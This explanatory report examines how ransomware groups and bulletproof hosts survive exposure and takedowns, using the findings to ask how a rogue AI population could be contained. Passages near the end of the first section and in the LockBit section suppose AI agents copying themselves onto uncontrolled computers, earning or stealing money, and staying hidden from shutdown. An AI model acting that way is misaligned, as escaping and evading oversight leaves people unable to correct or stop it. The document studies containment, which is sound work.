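# Visible but not stopped: what long-running cybercrime shows about containing rogue AI

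## What does it mean for a criminal operation to be known but not stopped?

Ransomware is software that encrypts an organisation's files so that nobody can read them without a key, which the attackers offer to sell. An extortion group may also run a leak site, a website where it names its victims and threatens to publish their data. This puts pressure on victims who have good backups and don't need the key, but it only works if people look at the site. N0n, a group that researchers first observed in September 2026, posts the industry and country of an unnamed company and adds the name about a week later. On 11 November it listed a British fashion and home retailer, and the following week it named Next. Infosecurity Magazine's *Ransomware Attacks Hit Record Monthly High in November* (2026) gives figures from the research firm Comparitech, which counted 180 claims by N0n that month, 124 of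 which named the victim.

Anyone can follow these groups without special access. Ransomware.live, a public tracker created by the security researcher Julien Mousqueton, logs new listings daily. For 14 August 2026 it showed 52 victims, of which a group called The Gentlemen claimed 18 and another called Qilin claimed 8. In the third quarter, the security company Check Point counted 2,830 listed victims, the most on record, and 117 active ransomware brands, according to Help Net Security's *Ransomware gangs keep multiplying, even as fewer victims pay* (2026). But researchers at NCC Group, another security firm, could not conclusively tie any of the newer brands to a country or an earlier gang, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Ransomware Attacks Surge 23% in October Following Record Quarter* (2026).

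The servers are hard to find too. Leak sites generally run on Tor, which passes traffic through a chain of relays so that a visitor never learns the server's address. A group called DeadLock put its site on smart contracts, programs on a blockchain. Many computers hold a copy of the blockchain, so police have no single server to seize.

A listing is a claim by criminals, and it needs checking. By early December, victims had confirmed only 74 of the 1,122 attacks that Comparitech counted for November. Trackers also disagree. Comparitech's total for the third quarter was 2,627, with 247 confirmed, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Q3 2026 Sets New Record for Ransomware Attacks* (2026). Check Point's total was about 200 higher. The lists also omit victims who paid, as Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) and National Crime Agency (NCA) noted in *Ransomware, extortion and the cyber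 crime ecosystem* (2023). The NCA believes that victims report fewer than one incident in ten to law enforcement, according to *Organised Cybercrime*, a commentary from RUSI, the London defence think tank. The public record is therefore good evidence that these groups are active, but it gives only a rough idea of how active they are.

### Ransomware-as-a-service and the takedown

Many of these brands use a business model called ransomware-as-a-service. A core team supplies the extortion software and the negotiation and leak sites, attackers known as affiliates use them, and the two groups split the ransoms.

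An attack typically begins when someone gains a foothold in a company's network, often by scanning the internet for devices that lack a security update or by trying passwords from old data breaches. That person may be the affiliate or an initial access broker, who sells footholds to whoever will run the attack. Help Net Security's *Ransomware access brokers are moving their deals off public forums* (2026) reports that the security firm ZeroFox found basic access selling for under $500 by the third quarter of 2026, and administrator credentials for a whole Windows network averaging about $8,000. The affiliate copies whatever data looks valuable, runs the core team's software to encrypt the network, and demands payment. If the victim doesn't pay, the attackers publish the data on the leak site. Investigators call this combination double extortion. RUSI traces it to 2019, when the criminals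 behind the Maze ransomware started stealing data as well as locking it. It is now standard. FBI, CISA and partners' *#StopRansomware* (2026), an advisory on a group called Gunra, describes the same method in a service that opened to affiliates only that year. A victim who pays has only the criminals' promise to delete the data. MIP Holdings, a South African technology company, paid The Gentlemen to delete its data, and the group later began listing MIP's clients.

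Each step in the chain can have a different owner, who sells the result to the next. Forums, money launderers and hosting companies support the whole trade. Some of these companies offer bulletproof hosting, which means they rent out servers and ignore complaints and police requests about what their customers do. Programmers who can write good encryption software are scarce, and most of them work for several groups at once, according to The Record's *UK government urged to get on ‘forward foot’ with ransomware*, a 2024 news report. By contrast, the group behind Conti, now defunct, once had between 65 and 100 salaried staff and its own HR department. Readers can therefore learn little from the name on a leak site about how many people work under it or how long they have been in the trade.

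A takedown is a coordinated seizure or disabling of an operation's servers, domains or accounts. In February 2024, for example, the NCA and its partners seized LockBit's leak site and used it to publish information about the group. Takedowns act on machines, but arrests sometimes accompany them. When Spanish and German police dismantled the group KillSec in 2026, they detained three people, including a suspected 16-year-old operator. But The Record notes that such operations are generally not expected to lead to arrests, and if the core members live in a country that won't extradite them, police may never arrest them.

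### Detection and attribution

Detection has at least three levels: learning that an operation exists and is active, finding where its machines are, and identifying who runs it. An investigator can reach one level without reaching the next.

Anyone who reads a leak site knows that the operation exists. It takes more work to learn how the attackers get in, which tools they run and what traces they leave behind. US agencies have learned these things about Medusa, a ransomware-as-a-service that investigators first identified in June 2021. CISA, FBI and HHS's *#StopRansomware* (2025) describes Medusa's techniques to help defenders. The agencies updated the advisory in August 2026 with findings from FBI investigations as recent as that April, nearly five years after Medusa was first identified.

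Locating every machine is harder still, and a takedown depends on it. A list of known techniques helps a hospital block an intrusion, but it does not include the address of every server that Medusa's developers and affiliates rent. If police seize half of those servers, the operators may be able to carry on with the rest.

Detection can also get worse over time, sometimes because of police action. Access brokers used to advertise on dark web forums, where security firms read the listings as an early warning. Authorities seized the forums XSS in July 2025 and RAMP in January 2026, and a third forum, LeakBase, went down in March 2026. Public listings fell from about 620 a quarter in early 2025 to about 370 in early 2026. ZeroFox thinks it very likely that crime did not fall with them, because brokers had moved their deals into private channels, most often the encrypted messenger Tox. Criminals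 partly control how much outsiders can see of their market. Ransomware groups name their victims publicly because publicity helps them get paid, but brokers can sell access without advertising publicly.

Attribution means establishing who is responsible, and the answer can name a group, a person, a company or a state.

The group is usually the easiest to identify because it claims attacks under a name, but the name is weak evidence of who was involved. In September 2026, someone using the name ShinyHunters reportedly broke into the leak site of a rival group, Cl0p, and demanded payment and a public apology. Researchers then questioned whether the intruders were ShinyHunters or other criminals using the name. NCC Group also notes that N0n and its contemporaries are newly observed brands, and that the people behind them may have worked for older ones. A single attack can be even harder to attribute,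 and the NCSC and NCA consider it often impossible to name one responsible actor because brokers, affiliates and core teams share the work.

Attributing an operation to a person means linking an online alias to a legal name, which allows governments to indict or sanction that person. Britain did so for the first time in a cyber case in February 2023, when it joined the United States in sanctioning seven Russians from the Conti-Trickbot group. Attribution to a company is most useful against suppliers, such as hosting firms. Authorities can target a hosting firm's registration, bank account and business partners even when they can't identify the hackers who rent from it.

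A state's responsibility for a criminal operation depends on whether it directs the operation, takes a share of the proceeds, or just leaves it alone. The NCA assessed in 2023 that some prominent Russian-language ransomware groups have links to the Russian state, and that in most instances those links very probably "extend only to tolerance of their activities". Tolerance is enough to create a safe haven, a country whose authorities do not arrest or extradite the people behind an operation that harms foreigners. It is also why correctly naming those people can be of so little practical use. RUSI attributes the limits on British police largely to the concentration of ransomware operators in such countries, especially Russia.

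### Disruption and suppression

Disruption is action that keeps an operation from working at its usual level, even briefly. Suppression is disruption that lasts, so that the operation ends or stays far below its former size. Much of the confusion over whether the police are winning comes from failing to distinguish the two.

British law enforcement makes disruption its main measure of success. The National Crime Agency (2026) records a disruption when its activity leaves a criminal group or individual "unable to operate at their usual level of criminality". It also records disruptions that reduce the threat from a whole type of crime without affecting any particular group.

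The wording about groups sets no time limit, so it covers a gang that loses its servers for a fortnight as well as one that never comes back. It does not require anyone to face a court, and it does not address whether total crime fell or whether there was displacement, the move of criminals, customers or activity to another service after one closes. *Lifting the lid on 'disruption'* (Skidmore, 2023), a paper for the Police Foundation, a British think tank, raises each of these problems and finds that disruption has no single authoritative definition. It also points out that disruption can happen without justice, and that justice does not always bring disruption, since some people go on offending from prison.

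The counting method adds to the difficulty. The *Lead Responsible Officer Guidance* (2023), written for the British police officers who manage the response to an organised crime group, treats each disruption as an event, so officers can record several against the same group. The NCA recorded 7,580 disruptions in the year to March 2026, up 6% and its highest figure so far. In the same report, it assessed that the overall threat from serious and organised crime had grown and would probably grow again. The threat might have grown faster without the disruptions, but a count of events can't show whether it would have. Skidmore reports that the National Audit Office, Britain's public spending watchdog, concluded in 2019 that counting disruptions was not a sufficient indicator of success.

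The agencies recognise this. The guidance tells officers to consider how easily a group could replace what it has lost. The National Crime Agency also keeps a separate tally of "high impact" disruptions, which must have a significant and lasting effect on a group, an individual or a vulnerability. This tally comes closer to measuring suppression, and it is much smaller, with 446 disruptions in the year against a target of 452.

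There is a decent case for disrupting a criminal operation even without suppressing it. Criminal investigation is slow and expensive, and prosecution is sometimes impossible when the suspects live abroad. Rafe Pilling, a threat researcher at the security firm Secureworks, told The Record that groups often re-form under another brand after a technical disruption, but that for a while in between "people are not getting ransomed". That period matters a lot to a hospital that would have been attacked next, even though nobody has stopped the operation.

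Real cases don't follow a fixed order in which police detect an operation, work out who runs it, disrupt it and finally suppress it. The guidance tells officers that they can disrupt a group at any time, even without a complete intelligence picture, and warns that the group will go on causing harm while they collect more intelligence. In 2023, for example, an FBI-led operation disabled Qakbot, a network of infected computers under remote control (a botnet) that had reached 700,000 machines. The US Justice Department did not publicly name the man it accuses of leading Qakbot until May 2025. Investigators may well have known who he was earlier, since indictments can stay sealed for months, but they did not have to accuse him publicly before disabling the network.

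A criminal group can also keep operating after its alleged leader is publicly indicted. The United States indicted Maksim Yakubets, the alleged leader of the Russian group Evil Corp, in 2019. The NCSC and NCA later described how Evil Corp responded to indictments, sanctions and rewards by using other criminals' services to distance itself from its own brand. Their account is evidence about the group and doesn't show how Yakubets himself spent his time.

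### Three senses of containment

Containment means holding an operation or population within a limit. People use the word for at least three different limits, so a claim that something "is contained" can be true for one and false for another.

The strictest limit is zero, which means containment requires eliminating the operation. It fails if even one server or member survives with the means to rebuild.

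A looser limit is a ceiling on size, where the operation survives but does not grow past some number of members, machines or victims. A ceiling on each group does not limit the whole population, because police could in principle keep every group small while the number of groups grows. Check Point found that the ten most active ransomware groups accounted for 71% of listed victims in the first quarter of 2026 and only 49% in the third. The biggest groups lost share while the total rose to a record, because dozens of smaller brands joined in.

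The last meaning of "contained" is that harm stays below some limit, whatever happens to the numbers. The National Crime Agency uses the word in roughly this way when it suggests that the British firearms threat is "currently contained". Shootings had been falling since August 2025 and reached their lowest level in January 2026, though the gun trade continued and criminals' demand remained strong.

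In ransomware, too, size and harm do not always rise together. The number of victims on leak sites keeps rising, yet the analysis firm Chainalysis estimates that only 28% of victims paid in 2025, the lowest rate on record. But ransoms are only part of the harm. When the Berlin state government refused to pay a group called Rhysida in 2026, the group published about 5.8 terabytes of stolen data, including citizens' personal information.

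The same terms apply to a rogue AI population, which would be a set of AI agents that run and copy themselves on computers that no developer or authority controls. The agents might rent those computers with money they had earned or stolen, or break into them. A version of *AI 2027* titled "Rogue Replication Timeline" is a fictional scenario in which such agents spread from mid-2026 and reach about 100,000 instances by that November, most of them occupied with making money. The hopeful view is that a population of that size could hardly stay hidden, and that people would shut it down once they saw it, since somebody can always switch off the processors it needs. Ransomware gives a reason to doubt the second half of this view. Its operators need computers too, and thousands of people watch them work, yet some of their services have lasted for years. But ransomware groups have human members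 whom a friendly government can shelter, and AI agents would not have that protection in the same form. The agents would also have less reason to announce themselves, unless they took up extortion. Anyone who expects a visible AI population to be contained therefore has to specify how much of it people could see, including whether they could see which machines it was running on, and whether "contained" means gone, small or harmless.

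## How have named ransomware groups stayed in business?

Evil Corp and LockBit have both outlasted actions that governments announced as serious blows. Evil Corp did so by discarding its names while keeping some of its leading people. LockBit has continued under the same name, though it lost much of its business.

### Evil Corp

Evil Corp grew out of older gangs that police had already disrupted. Its founder, Maksim Yakubets, probably got into cybercrime around 2007, according to *Evil Corp* (2024), a history of the group by the National Crime Agency. By 2009 he was spreading malware with several other well-known criminals, and in 2010 police arrested members of the crew behind one such program, Jabber Zeus. From 2011 Yakubets belonged to The Business Club, a gang that ran a successor called GameOver Zeus. Law enforcement took GameOver Zeus down in 2014. Shortly afterwards, according to the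 security company CrowdStrike, Yakubets formed Evil Corp with Igor Turashev and Aleksandr Ryzhenkov.

Evil Corp's main product was Dridex, malware launched in June 2014 that stole online banking logins. The group also rented out parts of its network of infected computers to affiliates, much as ransomware services do now. Yakubets brought in his father, his brother and two cousins, and members worked from premises in Moscow that included two cafés. The NCA thinks their skill at laundering money probably helped them more than their technical ability. In mid-2017 they started using Dridex to install their own ransomware, BitPaymer, on the networks of large organisations. Two years later Turashev fell out with Yakubets and led the development of a separate strain, DoppelPaymer.

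On 5 December 2019 the United States sanctioned 17 people and seven organisations tied to the group and offered up to $5 million for information leading to Yakubets's arrest, according to WorldECR's *US Treasury unveils sweeping sanctions against Russia cybercriminal group*. Prosecutors unsealed a ten-count indictment of Yakubets and Turashev the same day. PBS's *2 Russians charged in multimillion dollar malware scheme* reports that US officials put the thefts at $100 million or more, from banks and other institutions in over 40 countries. Nobody had arrested either man, and the Butler Eagle, a Pennsylvania newspaper, noted that Russia and the United States have no extradition treaty.

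Sanctions can hurt a ransomware group even if its members never leave Russia. US law generally forbids Americans to pay a sanctioned party, so a victim who knows that its attacker is Evil Corp, a sanctioned group, takes a legal risk by paying the ransom. The group therefore has a strong commercial reason to hide its identity from victims.

Evil Corp stopped using Dridex, and its members abandoned their online accounts and restricted their movements. In mid-2020 the group began deploying a new ransomware strain called WastedLocker, which investigators also attributed to it. Four more strains followed over 2020 and 2021, named Hades, Phoenix Locker, PayloadBIN and Macaw. All four had similar code. Analysts can compare the code of differently named strains, which limits what a new name can hide.

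From 2022 some of the remaining members hid their involvement better by becoming affiliates of LockBit. An attack with LockBit's software could have come from any of its nearly 200 affiliates. The National Crime Agency identified Ryzhenkov, Yakubets's deputy, as an affiliate only by analysing data from LockBit's systems.

Evil Corp also had ties to the Russian state. The NCA says that before 2019, Russian intelligence services tasked the group with cyberattacks and espionage against NATO allies. Yakubets's father-in-law, Eduard Benderskiy, is a former senior officer of the FSB, Russia's domestic security service. After the December 2019 sanctions, he used his influence to provide senior members with security and to keep the Russian authorities from pursuing them. *Operation Cronos continues*, by the security company Sophos, calls the links beyond Benderskiy's protection "less clear" and notes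 that the state tasking described by investigators appears to predate the 2019 indictment. So the evidence that the group was protected after 2019 is stronger than the evidence that it was still working for the state.

Britain, the United States and Australia imposed more sanctions on 1 October 2024. The US list covered seven people and two entities, according to Kyiv Independent's *US sanctions Russia-based cybercrime group 'Evil Corp'*, and Britain's included Yakubets's father and Benderskiy. The US Justice Department also unsealed an indictment of Ryzhenkov over BitPaymer.

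The NCA says in *Evil Corp* that the 2019 measures had weakened the group by then: its success and influence had "dwindled", and many original members had probably moved on to other activity. The agency helped prepare those measures, so it isn't a neutral judge, but the details it gives are consistent with a group under strain. The group gave up its best-known product, and its members came to distrust one another. Still, one attack with Phoenix Locker after the sanctions brought in a ransom of $40 million, the largest on record at the time. Turashev also seems to have lived fairly openly. In December 2022 he and his company came third in a hackathon organised by the Wagner group, the Russian mercenary company.

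### The action against SocGholish

When Evil Corp gave up Dridex, it needed another way into its victims' networks, and the NCA says it switched to SocGholish, malware that spreads through legitimate websites. The operators break into sites built with WordPress, the most widely used software for publishing websites, and add a hidden script. The script checks that each visitor isn't a site administrator or an automated scanner and hasn't seen the trick before. Proofpoint's *Sayonara, SocGholish* describes how the script then waits for the mouse to move at least ten times before replacing the whole page with a fake browser update. Anyone who downloads and runs the "update" gives the attackers access they can use to install ransomware.

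On 18 June 2026 police from the Netherlands, Canada, the United States and Germany announced that they had taken down 106 servers and domains and cleaned 14,971 infected websites. The action was part of Operation Endgame, a long-running international campaign against malware services. The Dutch police's list of actions in *International law enforcement initiate hunt on malware group SocGholish* includes no arrests. A day later, Canadian police added that the operation had disinfected 2,488 computers, according to Help Net Security's *Law enforcement hits SocGholish* (2026).

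It is less certain that the action hurt Evil Corp itself. Dutch police describe SocGholish as malware that Evil Corp uses, and give the group a "pivotal role in international cybercrime", which is hard to reconcile with the British view that its influence had dwindled. Proofpoint has tracked the operators of SocGholish since 2018 and calls them TA569. It attributes the link to Evil Corp to public reporting, and in an earlier report it declined to treat TA569 and the people who carry out the later ransomware attacks as the same actors. TA569 looks more like a supplier with Evil Corp among its customers. Proofpoint also links SocGholish infections to LockBit and to another ransomware service, RansomHub. If that is right, several groups lost a way into victims' networks, but all of them remained free to find another.

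Between May 2023 and May 2026, SocGholish's operators held the usernames and passwords for about 1.44 million WordPress installations, according to Shadowserver, a nonprofit that helps police notify victims of cybercrime. Police cleaned a number of sites equal to roughly 1% of that total. That percentage somewhat understates what police achieved, since many of the 1.44 million sites never carried the malicious script and some of the passwords must be out of date by now. Canadian police also say that their technique will keep cleaned sites from being infected again, but a site remains vulnerable if its owner never reads the warning and never changes the password.

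Security firms that worked with the police expected the action against SocGholish to have a real effect but were unsure how long it would last. Infoblox had found that nearly 55% of its customers' networks tried to contact SocGholish's servers over a five-month period, though very few of those attempts led to an infected machine. It expected activity to fall but, in comments to Help Net Security, wondered how quickly the operators would rebuild or change their methods. Proofpoint thought the action probably wouldn't affect TA2726 much. TA2726 is a separate business that directs web traffic to SocGholish and at least one other malware operation. Proofpoint also tracks nearly a dozen groups that use hacked websites in a similar way.

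### LockBit and Operation Cronos

*LockBit 5.0*, an analysis by the incident response company Arete, dates LockBit's first appearance to September 2019, while Trend Micro's *Unveiling the Fallout* dates the start of the group's operations to early 2020. The group used the affiliate model, keeping 20% of each ransom, and steadily improved its ransomware. It released a second version in June 2021, a Linux version that October, a third version called LockBit Black in March 2022 and a macOS version in April 2023. A disgruntled affiliate leaked the builder for LockBit Black, the program that generates working copies of the ransomware. Attackers with no connection to the group have used it ever since, which makes later counts of "LockBit attacks" harder to interpret.

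By 2023 LockBit was the largest ransomware service in the world. Trend Micro attributes 25% to 33% of that year's ransomware attacks to it, and the security company Check Point attributes 20% to 30% of all leak-site postings to it before its takedown. LockBit also gained when police knocked out the servers of ALPHV, another large service, in December 2023. LockBit's administrator, who used the name LockBitSupp, advertised that ALPHV's affiliates were welcome. Twenty affiliates registered with LockBit that month, compared with 173 over the previous 18 months. Some criminals later found it suspicious that LockBit had lured these people in shortly before police got into its systems.

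Operation Cronos became visible at about 8 p.m. London time on 19 February 2024, when several of LockBit's sites began returning errors. An hour later they were back, with a notice that the National Crime Agency controlled them. The next day the leak site looked much as it had before, but the countdown timers that LockBit had used to threaten its victims now counted down to police announcements.

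Police used those announcements to attack the relationships that the business depended on. Affiliates relied on LockBit's core team to provide working software, keep their identities private and persuade victims that payment was worthwhile. The police release damaged all of this at once. Affiliates who logged into their control panel found a message, addressed to them personally, saying that law enforcement had taken over and might be in touch. The site displayed screenshots of the administrators' panel and a list of 193 affiliate accounts. Most of the usernames were common first names and revealed little, but affiliates could now see that police had read the group's records, including its chats with victims.

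Police also disclosed that the seized data showed LockBit had kept stolen files it had promised to delete once victims paid. They offered decryption keys too, so some victims no longer needed to buy one. Both measures threatened affiliates' income as well as their safety.

Two of the main Russian-language crime forums, Exploit and XSS, had recently banned LockBitSupp after complaints about his conduct, so he couldn't easily answer the police there. Police promised on the site to reveal who he was, and he responded by doubling a reward for his own identification to $20 million. When the countdown ended, police gave no name, but they claimed in their notice that he had engaged with law enforcement. Many criminals found this an anticlimax, and some thought he had called the police's bluff. Others concluded, as police presumably wanted, that he was an informer, and within an hour that rumour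 was spreading on Telegram. Trend Micro, which followed these conversations, could not confirm related claims that he cooperated with the FSB.

LockBitSupp was back within five days. On 24 February he opened a new leak site and listed the FBI's website as its first victim. When the timer ran out, the page held a long statement but no FBI data. He blamed the breach on a flaw in PHP, a common web programming language. Other criminals pointed out that the flaw was more than six months old, so he should have fixed it.

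The service was also harder to run after its return. LockBitSupp searched affiliates' past activity for infiltrators, removed affiliates who had never brought in a ransom, and demanded a deposit from new applicants. At least one seller of network access announced he would not deal with anyone from LockBit, although a dispute over an unpaid debt may also have influenced him.

In May 2024 authorities identified LockBitSupp as Dmitry Khoroshev, a Russian national, and the United States, Britain and Australia sanctioned him. A victim who paid LockBit might now be paying someone under sanctions, as had been true of the Evil Corp brand since 2019. Khoroshev had spent months telling affiliates that LockBit would carry on as before, which made it awkward to drop the name.

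Police could attack trust in LockBit only because the group worked with strangers. A population of AI agents that were all copies of one model might not need to recruit anyone, and if so, this method would be much less useful against them.

### Dismantled or recovered?

Two and a half years after Cronos, SC Media's *Operation Cronos dismantled LockBit ransomware group by undermining affiliate trust* (2026) described LockBit as a group that operated "from 2020 to 2024" and claimed more than 2,500 victims. The item is a short summary of an article in another trade publication, Dark Reading. Check Point had announced in autumn 2025 that LockBit was back and extorting new victims. The two accounts contradict each other less than they appear to, because SC Media was judging LockBit's size and market standing, while Check Point was addressing whether it was attacking anyone at all.

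The first count of victims after the takedown overstated LockBit's recovery. The group's new leak site listed 95 within weeks. Trend Micro compared the entries with older posts, checked the dates on the leaked files, and found that over two-thirds were victims LockBit had attacked before the takedown and was now reposting. Some others had recently appeared on other groups' sites, mostly ALPHV's. Seven entries vanished before anyone could date the attacks, and LockBit had published no data to check for another 14. If these categories don't overlap, at most about ten of the 95 were demonstrably new. Victims also appeared in batches, which suggests that one person was maintaining the site, and they came disproportionately from countries whose police had taken part in Cronos.

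Trend Micro also had evidence from its own security software rather than from the criminals. The software reports what it blocks or finds on customers' machines, and these reports showed a clear drop in LockBit infections, even after the company removed cases that involved the leaked builder. In the three weeks after the takedown, it found one small cluster of new activity, a campaign aimed at South Korea. In one of the negotiations, the attackers asked for $2,800, a tiny sum by LockBit's standards. Trend Micro had some stake in the operation's success because it had supplied analysis for the police to publish on the seized site, but anyone could check the reposted victims against LockBit's old pages.

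LockBit announced version 4.0 in December 2024 and released it to affiliates in February 2025, but Arete, a firm that responds to attacks on companies, saw no incidents involving it in 2025. Arete sees only part of the market, but if LockBit had still accounted for a quarter of all attacks, as it once did, it would have been hard to miss.

At the start of September 2025, LockBitSupp announced LockBit 5.0 on a forum called RAMP and invited affiliates to join for a deposit of about $500 in bitcoin. He also tried to rejoin XSS, which evidently still had members after its seizure that July, but they voted against readmitting him. Check Point identified a dozen organisations that the revived group attacked in September. The attacks hit Windows, Linux and virtual-machine servers in Europe, the Americas and Asia, so LockBit was still active. Half of them used the new version. The other half used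 LockBit Black and are weaker evidence of a comeback, because that version's builder had leaked and outsiders use it too.

Even all twelve attacks would be few by LockBit's earlier standard. If it had more than 2,500 victims between early 2020 and February 2024, it averaged about 50 a month, and far more in its busiest year. The figures aren't strictly comparable, because a single security company won't learn of every victim in a given month. Still, a dozen attacks is far short of the "full operational recovery" that Check Point thought might be confirmed in October. Check Point sells protection against ransomware and advertises it in the same article.

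In December 2025, LockBit opened another leak site and posted a larger number of names, over 100 in a short time. Arete rightly calls these victims "alleged", because LockBit had padded its list after the 2024 takedown to look busy and attract affiliates, and it had the same motive in 2025. The names show that someone was running the site and wanted attention, but they can't be compared with the pre-2024 totals as a count of attacks. Those earlier totals also include many of LockBit's own claims.

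The best recent evidence is Arete's ranking for October 2026, which draws on the company's internal data. Arete identified 31 named groups that month, the most of any month so far that year, and the three busiest were Akira, Settra and The Gentlemen. LockBit was not in the top three, though it may have ranked lower. Cronos clearly disrupted LockBit, which then stayed far below its former size for at least a year and a half. That counts as suppression, even though the group never disappeared. It is harder to tell whether LockBit has grown again during 2026.

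### The brand, the core team and the affiliates

When people say that a ransomware group "survived", they may mean its brand, its core team or its affiliates. Police can destroy one of these and leave the other two intact.

A ransomware group can easily change its name if its business doesn't depend on it. Evil Corp used at least five ransomware names in about two years and presumably lost little each time, because it mostly carried out its own attacks and didn't need to advertise to strangers. A ransomware service has more to lose by changing its name. Trend Micro compares these services with malware like Emotet and Qakbot, both of which reappeared some months after successful takedowns. Buyers wanted software that worked, and they came back when it was available again. Affiliates of a ransomware service also have to trust the operator with their money and identities, so an operator whose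 reputation has collapsed will often do better to start again under a new name. LockBitSupp kept the LockBit name, which was still associated with the sanctions and the February 2024 takedown.

The core teams of both groups largely stayed out of reach of law enforcement. Yakubets still had a $5 million bounty on him in October 2024, and Ryzhenkov had moved to LockBit. LockBitSupp was still posting on RAMP in the autumn of 2025. This matters because people who know how to write the software and launder the proceeds can start over. But LockBit's experience from September 2024 to September 2025 shows that a surviving core team can do little if few affiliates want to work with it.

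Affiliates are the hardest to follow and may be the most durable. When a service closes, they can take their skills, and sometimes their stolen network access, to a competitor. The rush of registrations after ALPHV's outage is one sign of this, and the names in LockBit's own records are another. One affiliate called himself Finn, an alias that a senior programmer in the TrickBot gang had used, and his account dates from a month after the related group Conti shut down. Trend Micro warns that this match might be a coincidence. Another affiliate used the name Stanton, which had belonged to someone who disguised malware for Conti. After Cronos, affiliates moved away from LockBit, and according to Check Point, rival services including RansomHub and Qilin tried to recruit them.

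It makes little difference to a victim which ransomware brand the attacker rents. Because affiliates move between brands, a fall in LockBit's numbers is a poor guide to whether its former users have stopped. The fall still matters, because some of them may have given up, and those who moved had to find a new service and earn its operators' trust.

### How long before anyone disrupted them?

The table shows how long five operations ran before a serious disruption. Two of them, Medusa and Qilin, have not yet had one. US investigators first identified Medusa in June 2021 and were still studying it in 2026. Qilin was established enough in 2024 to compete for LockBit's affiliates. In October 2026 German authorities announced the arrest of a Russian man, Vladimir K., whom they suspect of being a senior Qilin operator. Arete had seen no notable effect on the group's activity by the end of that month,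 though the arrest might yet help police find its servers and affiliates.

| Operation | First recorded | First serious disruption | Years between | Latest known state |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evil Corp | June 2014, when Dridex went into operation | December 2019, sanctions and indictments | About 5.5 | Some members active in Russia in October 2024; police hit linked malware in June 2026 |
| LockBit | September 2019 | February 2024, Operation Cronos | About 4.4 | New attacks from September 2025; not among the three busiest groups in October 2026 |
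| SocGholish (TA569) | 2018, when Proofpoint began tracking it | June 2026, Operation Endgame | About 8 | Lasting effect unclear |
| Medusa | June 2021 | None publicly known | More than 5 so far | Subject of an updated US advisory in August 2026 |
| Qilin | Active by 2024 | None publicly known | More than 2 so far | Active in October 2026, after the arrest of a suspected senior operator |

The intervals are only roughly comparable. Evil Corp's starts with the launch of its malware, so it includes any time before investigators knew about the gang, and ends with the earliest action against the group in the NCA's timeline. Qilin's true figure is probably higher than the one shown. SocGholish had been active for about a year before Proofpoint began to track it. Unlike the others, it supplies access to ransomware groups and doesn't extort victims itself.

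People also write about these operations because they lasted, so a random sample of ransomware groups would produce a different table. REvil, a Russian-speaking service that attacked the software company Kaseya, did not recover as they did. A multinational operation disrupted it in October 2021, and Romanian and Russian police then arrested members and seized millions in cash and cryptocurrency, according to Arete's *Surtr Ransomware Pays Tribute to REvil*. The group is now defunct. The makers of a later ransomware strain put a tribute to REvil in their software, though they probably had no direct connection with the group.

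## How do hosting companies for criminals survive exposure?

A ransomware group needs servers whatever name it uses, and bulletproof hosts will rent them out. Phishing gangs and state hackers often use the same companies.

These companies sell service that continues after complaints arrive. Virtualine, a host that the FBI moved against in October 2026, boasted on a hacking forum that it had "ignored more abuse than your last three therapists". Help Net Security's *FBI seizes Virtualine, bulletproof hosting provider that promised to shield criminals* (2026) describes an "additional protection plan" that Virtualine began selling in March 2026. The company promised that if police sent an official request about a customer, it would move the customer's server to an unconnected shell company and switch it back on.

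Other hosts are more discreet. A founder of Aeza, a Russian host, told Czech journalists that the company forwards complaints to the customer and considers its job done (Vejnbender, *From Darknet to Disinfo*, 2025). PQ.Hosting, a Moldovan company, promised much the same in a registry entry (reproduced in Recorded Future, *One Step Ahead*, 2025). Such a host can present itself as a lawful business with a few bad customers, and some of its customers may well be lawful.

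### What a bulletproof host depends on

A host buys or leases most of what it needs from other companies. Arnold (2026) lists these requirements in *Bulletproof Hosting*, written for Spamhaus, an organisation that publishes blocklists of abusive internet addresses. A host needs a registered company, internet addresses, usually a network number, connections to the wider internet, and space in a data centre. It also needs a way to take payment. In principle, each supplier could refuse to serve the host.

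The registered company is the easiest part of a criminal hosting business to replace. If a government sanctions the company or has it struck off, the owners can register another. Hosts used to favour Belize, Panama and the Seychelles, but many now register in the United Kingdom or certain US states, where a shell company attracts less suspicion.

Every server needs an IP address, the number that other computers use to reach it, and these are harder to get. The older and more useful type, IPv4, is scarce, and the regional registries that assign addresses have long waiting lists for it, so new hosts often go to brokers. A broker can cut off a criminal customer, but it earns money from that customer, and Arnold describes brokers who stall until the customer has already left. Some brokers lease a blocklisted range of addresses to an unsuspecting new customer, apparently to pressure Spamhaus into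 removing it from the list.

The network number, formally an autonomous system number, identifies a host's network to neighbouring networks. The host uses it to announce which addresses it can deliver traffic to, and its neighbours pass the announcement on. Registries issue these numbers, and losing one is a setback for a host. The security company Silent Push counted 50 bulletproof hosts that lost theirs in the year to October 2026. But US and British agencies warned in November 2025 that a host can get a new number in two to five business days and move the same addresses to it.

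A host also needs upstream carriers, larger networks that connect it to the rest of the internet. If every carrier refuses, the servers keep running but nobody can reach them. Arnold considers carriers and address brokers the best places to apply pressure, because their number is limited and a host can't easily do without them. The biggest carriers usually vet their customers well, so criminal hosts tend to connect through resellers and smaller intermediaries. An intermediary may have many lawful customers and a few criminal ones, and can answer a complaint by apologising for one bad client.

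*Malicious Infrastructure Finds Stability with aurologic GmbH*, by the security company Recorded Future, identifies aurologic, a carrier in Langen, Germany, as a common link between several companies suspected of hosting criminals. Aurologic's core business is legitimate, and it describes itself as neutral. Recorded Future couldn't establish why so many high-risk networks used it.

A data centre's operator can unplug a host's servers, and police with a warrant can seize them, but someone must first find out which building they are in. Some hosts send their traffic through a distant company that filters out denial-of-service attacks, which flood a site with traffic to knock it offline. Outsiders then see the filtering company's network instead of the servers' location.

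Banks can close accounts, and cryptocurrency exchanges can refuse suspicious deposits. Virtualine asked customers to send bitcoin to addresses that no exchange controlled, so no company could refuse the payments. Because bitcoin transactions are public, Chainalysis was able to link Virtualine's addresses to ransomware operators and criminal forums, which helped the investigators but did not block the payments.

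Spamhaus tries to change suppliers' incentives. If a broker or carrier keeps serving bulletproof hosts, Spamhaus blocklists the supplier's own networks, which also causes trouble for the supplier's lawful customers. Arnold says even the most stubborn suppliers eventually give in. He is describing his own organisation's method and gives no figures, but his claim is plausible, since lawful customers bring in more money and cause fewer problems.

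### McColo, November 2008

Pressure on carriers once cut worldwide spam by between half and three-quarters, depending on who measured it. McColo, a hosting company in San Jose, California, housed the control servers for several of the largest spam botnets. Brian Krebs, then a journalist at the *Washington Post*, sent evidence about the company to its two main carriers, Global Crossing and Hurricane Electric, which disconnected it on 11 November 2008.

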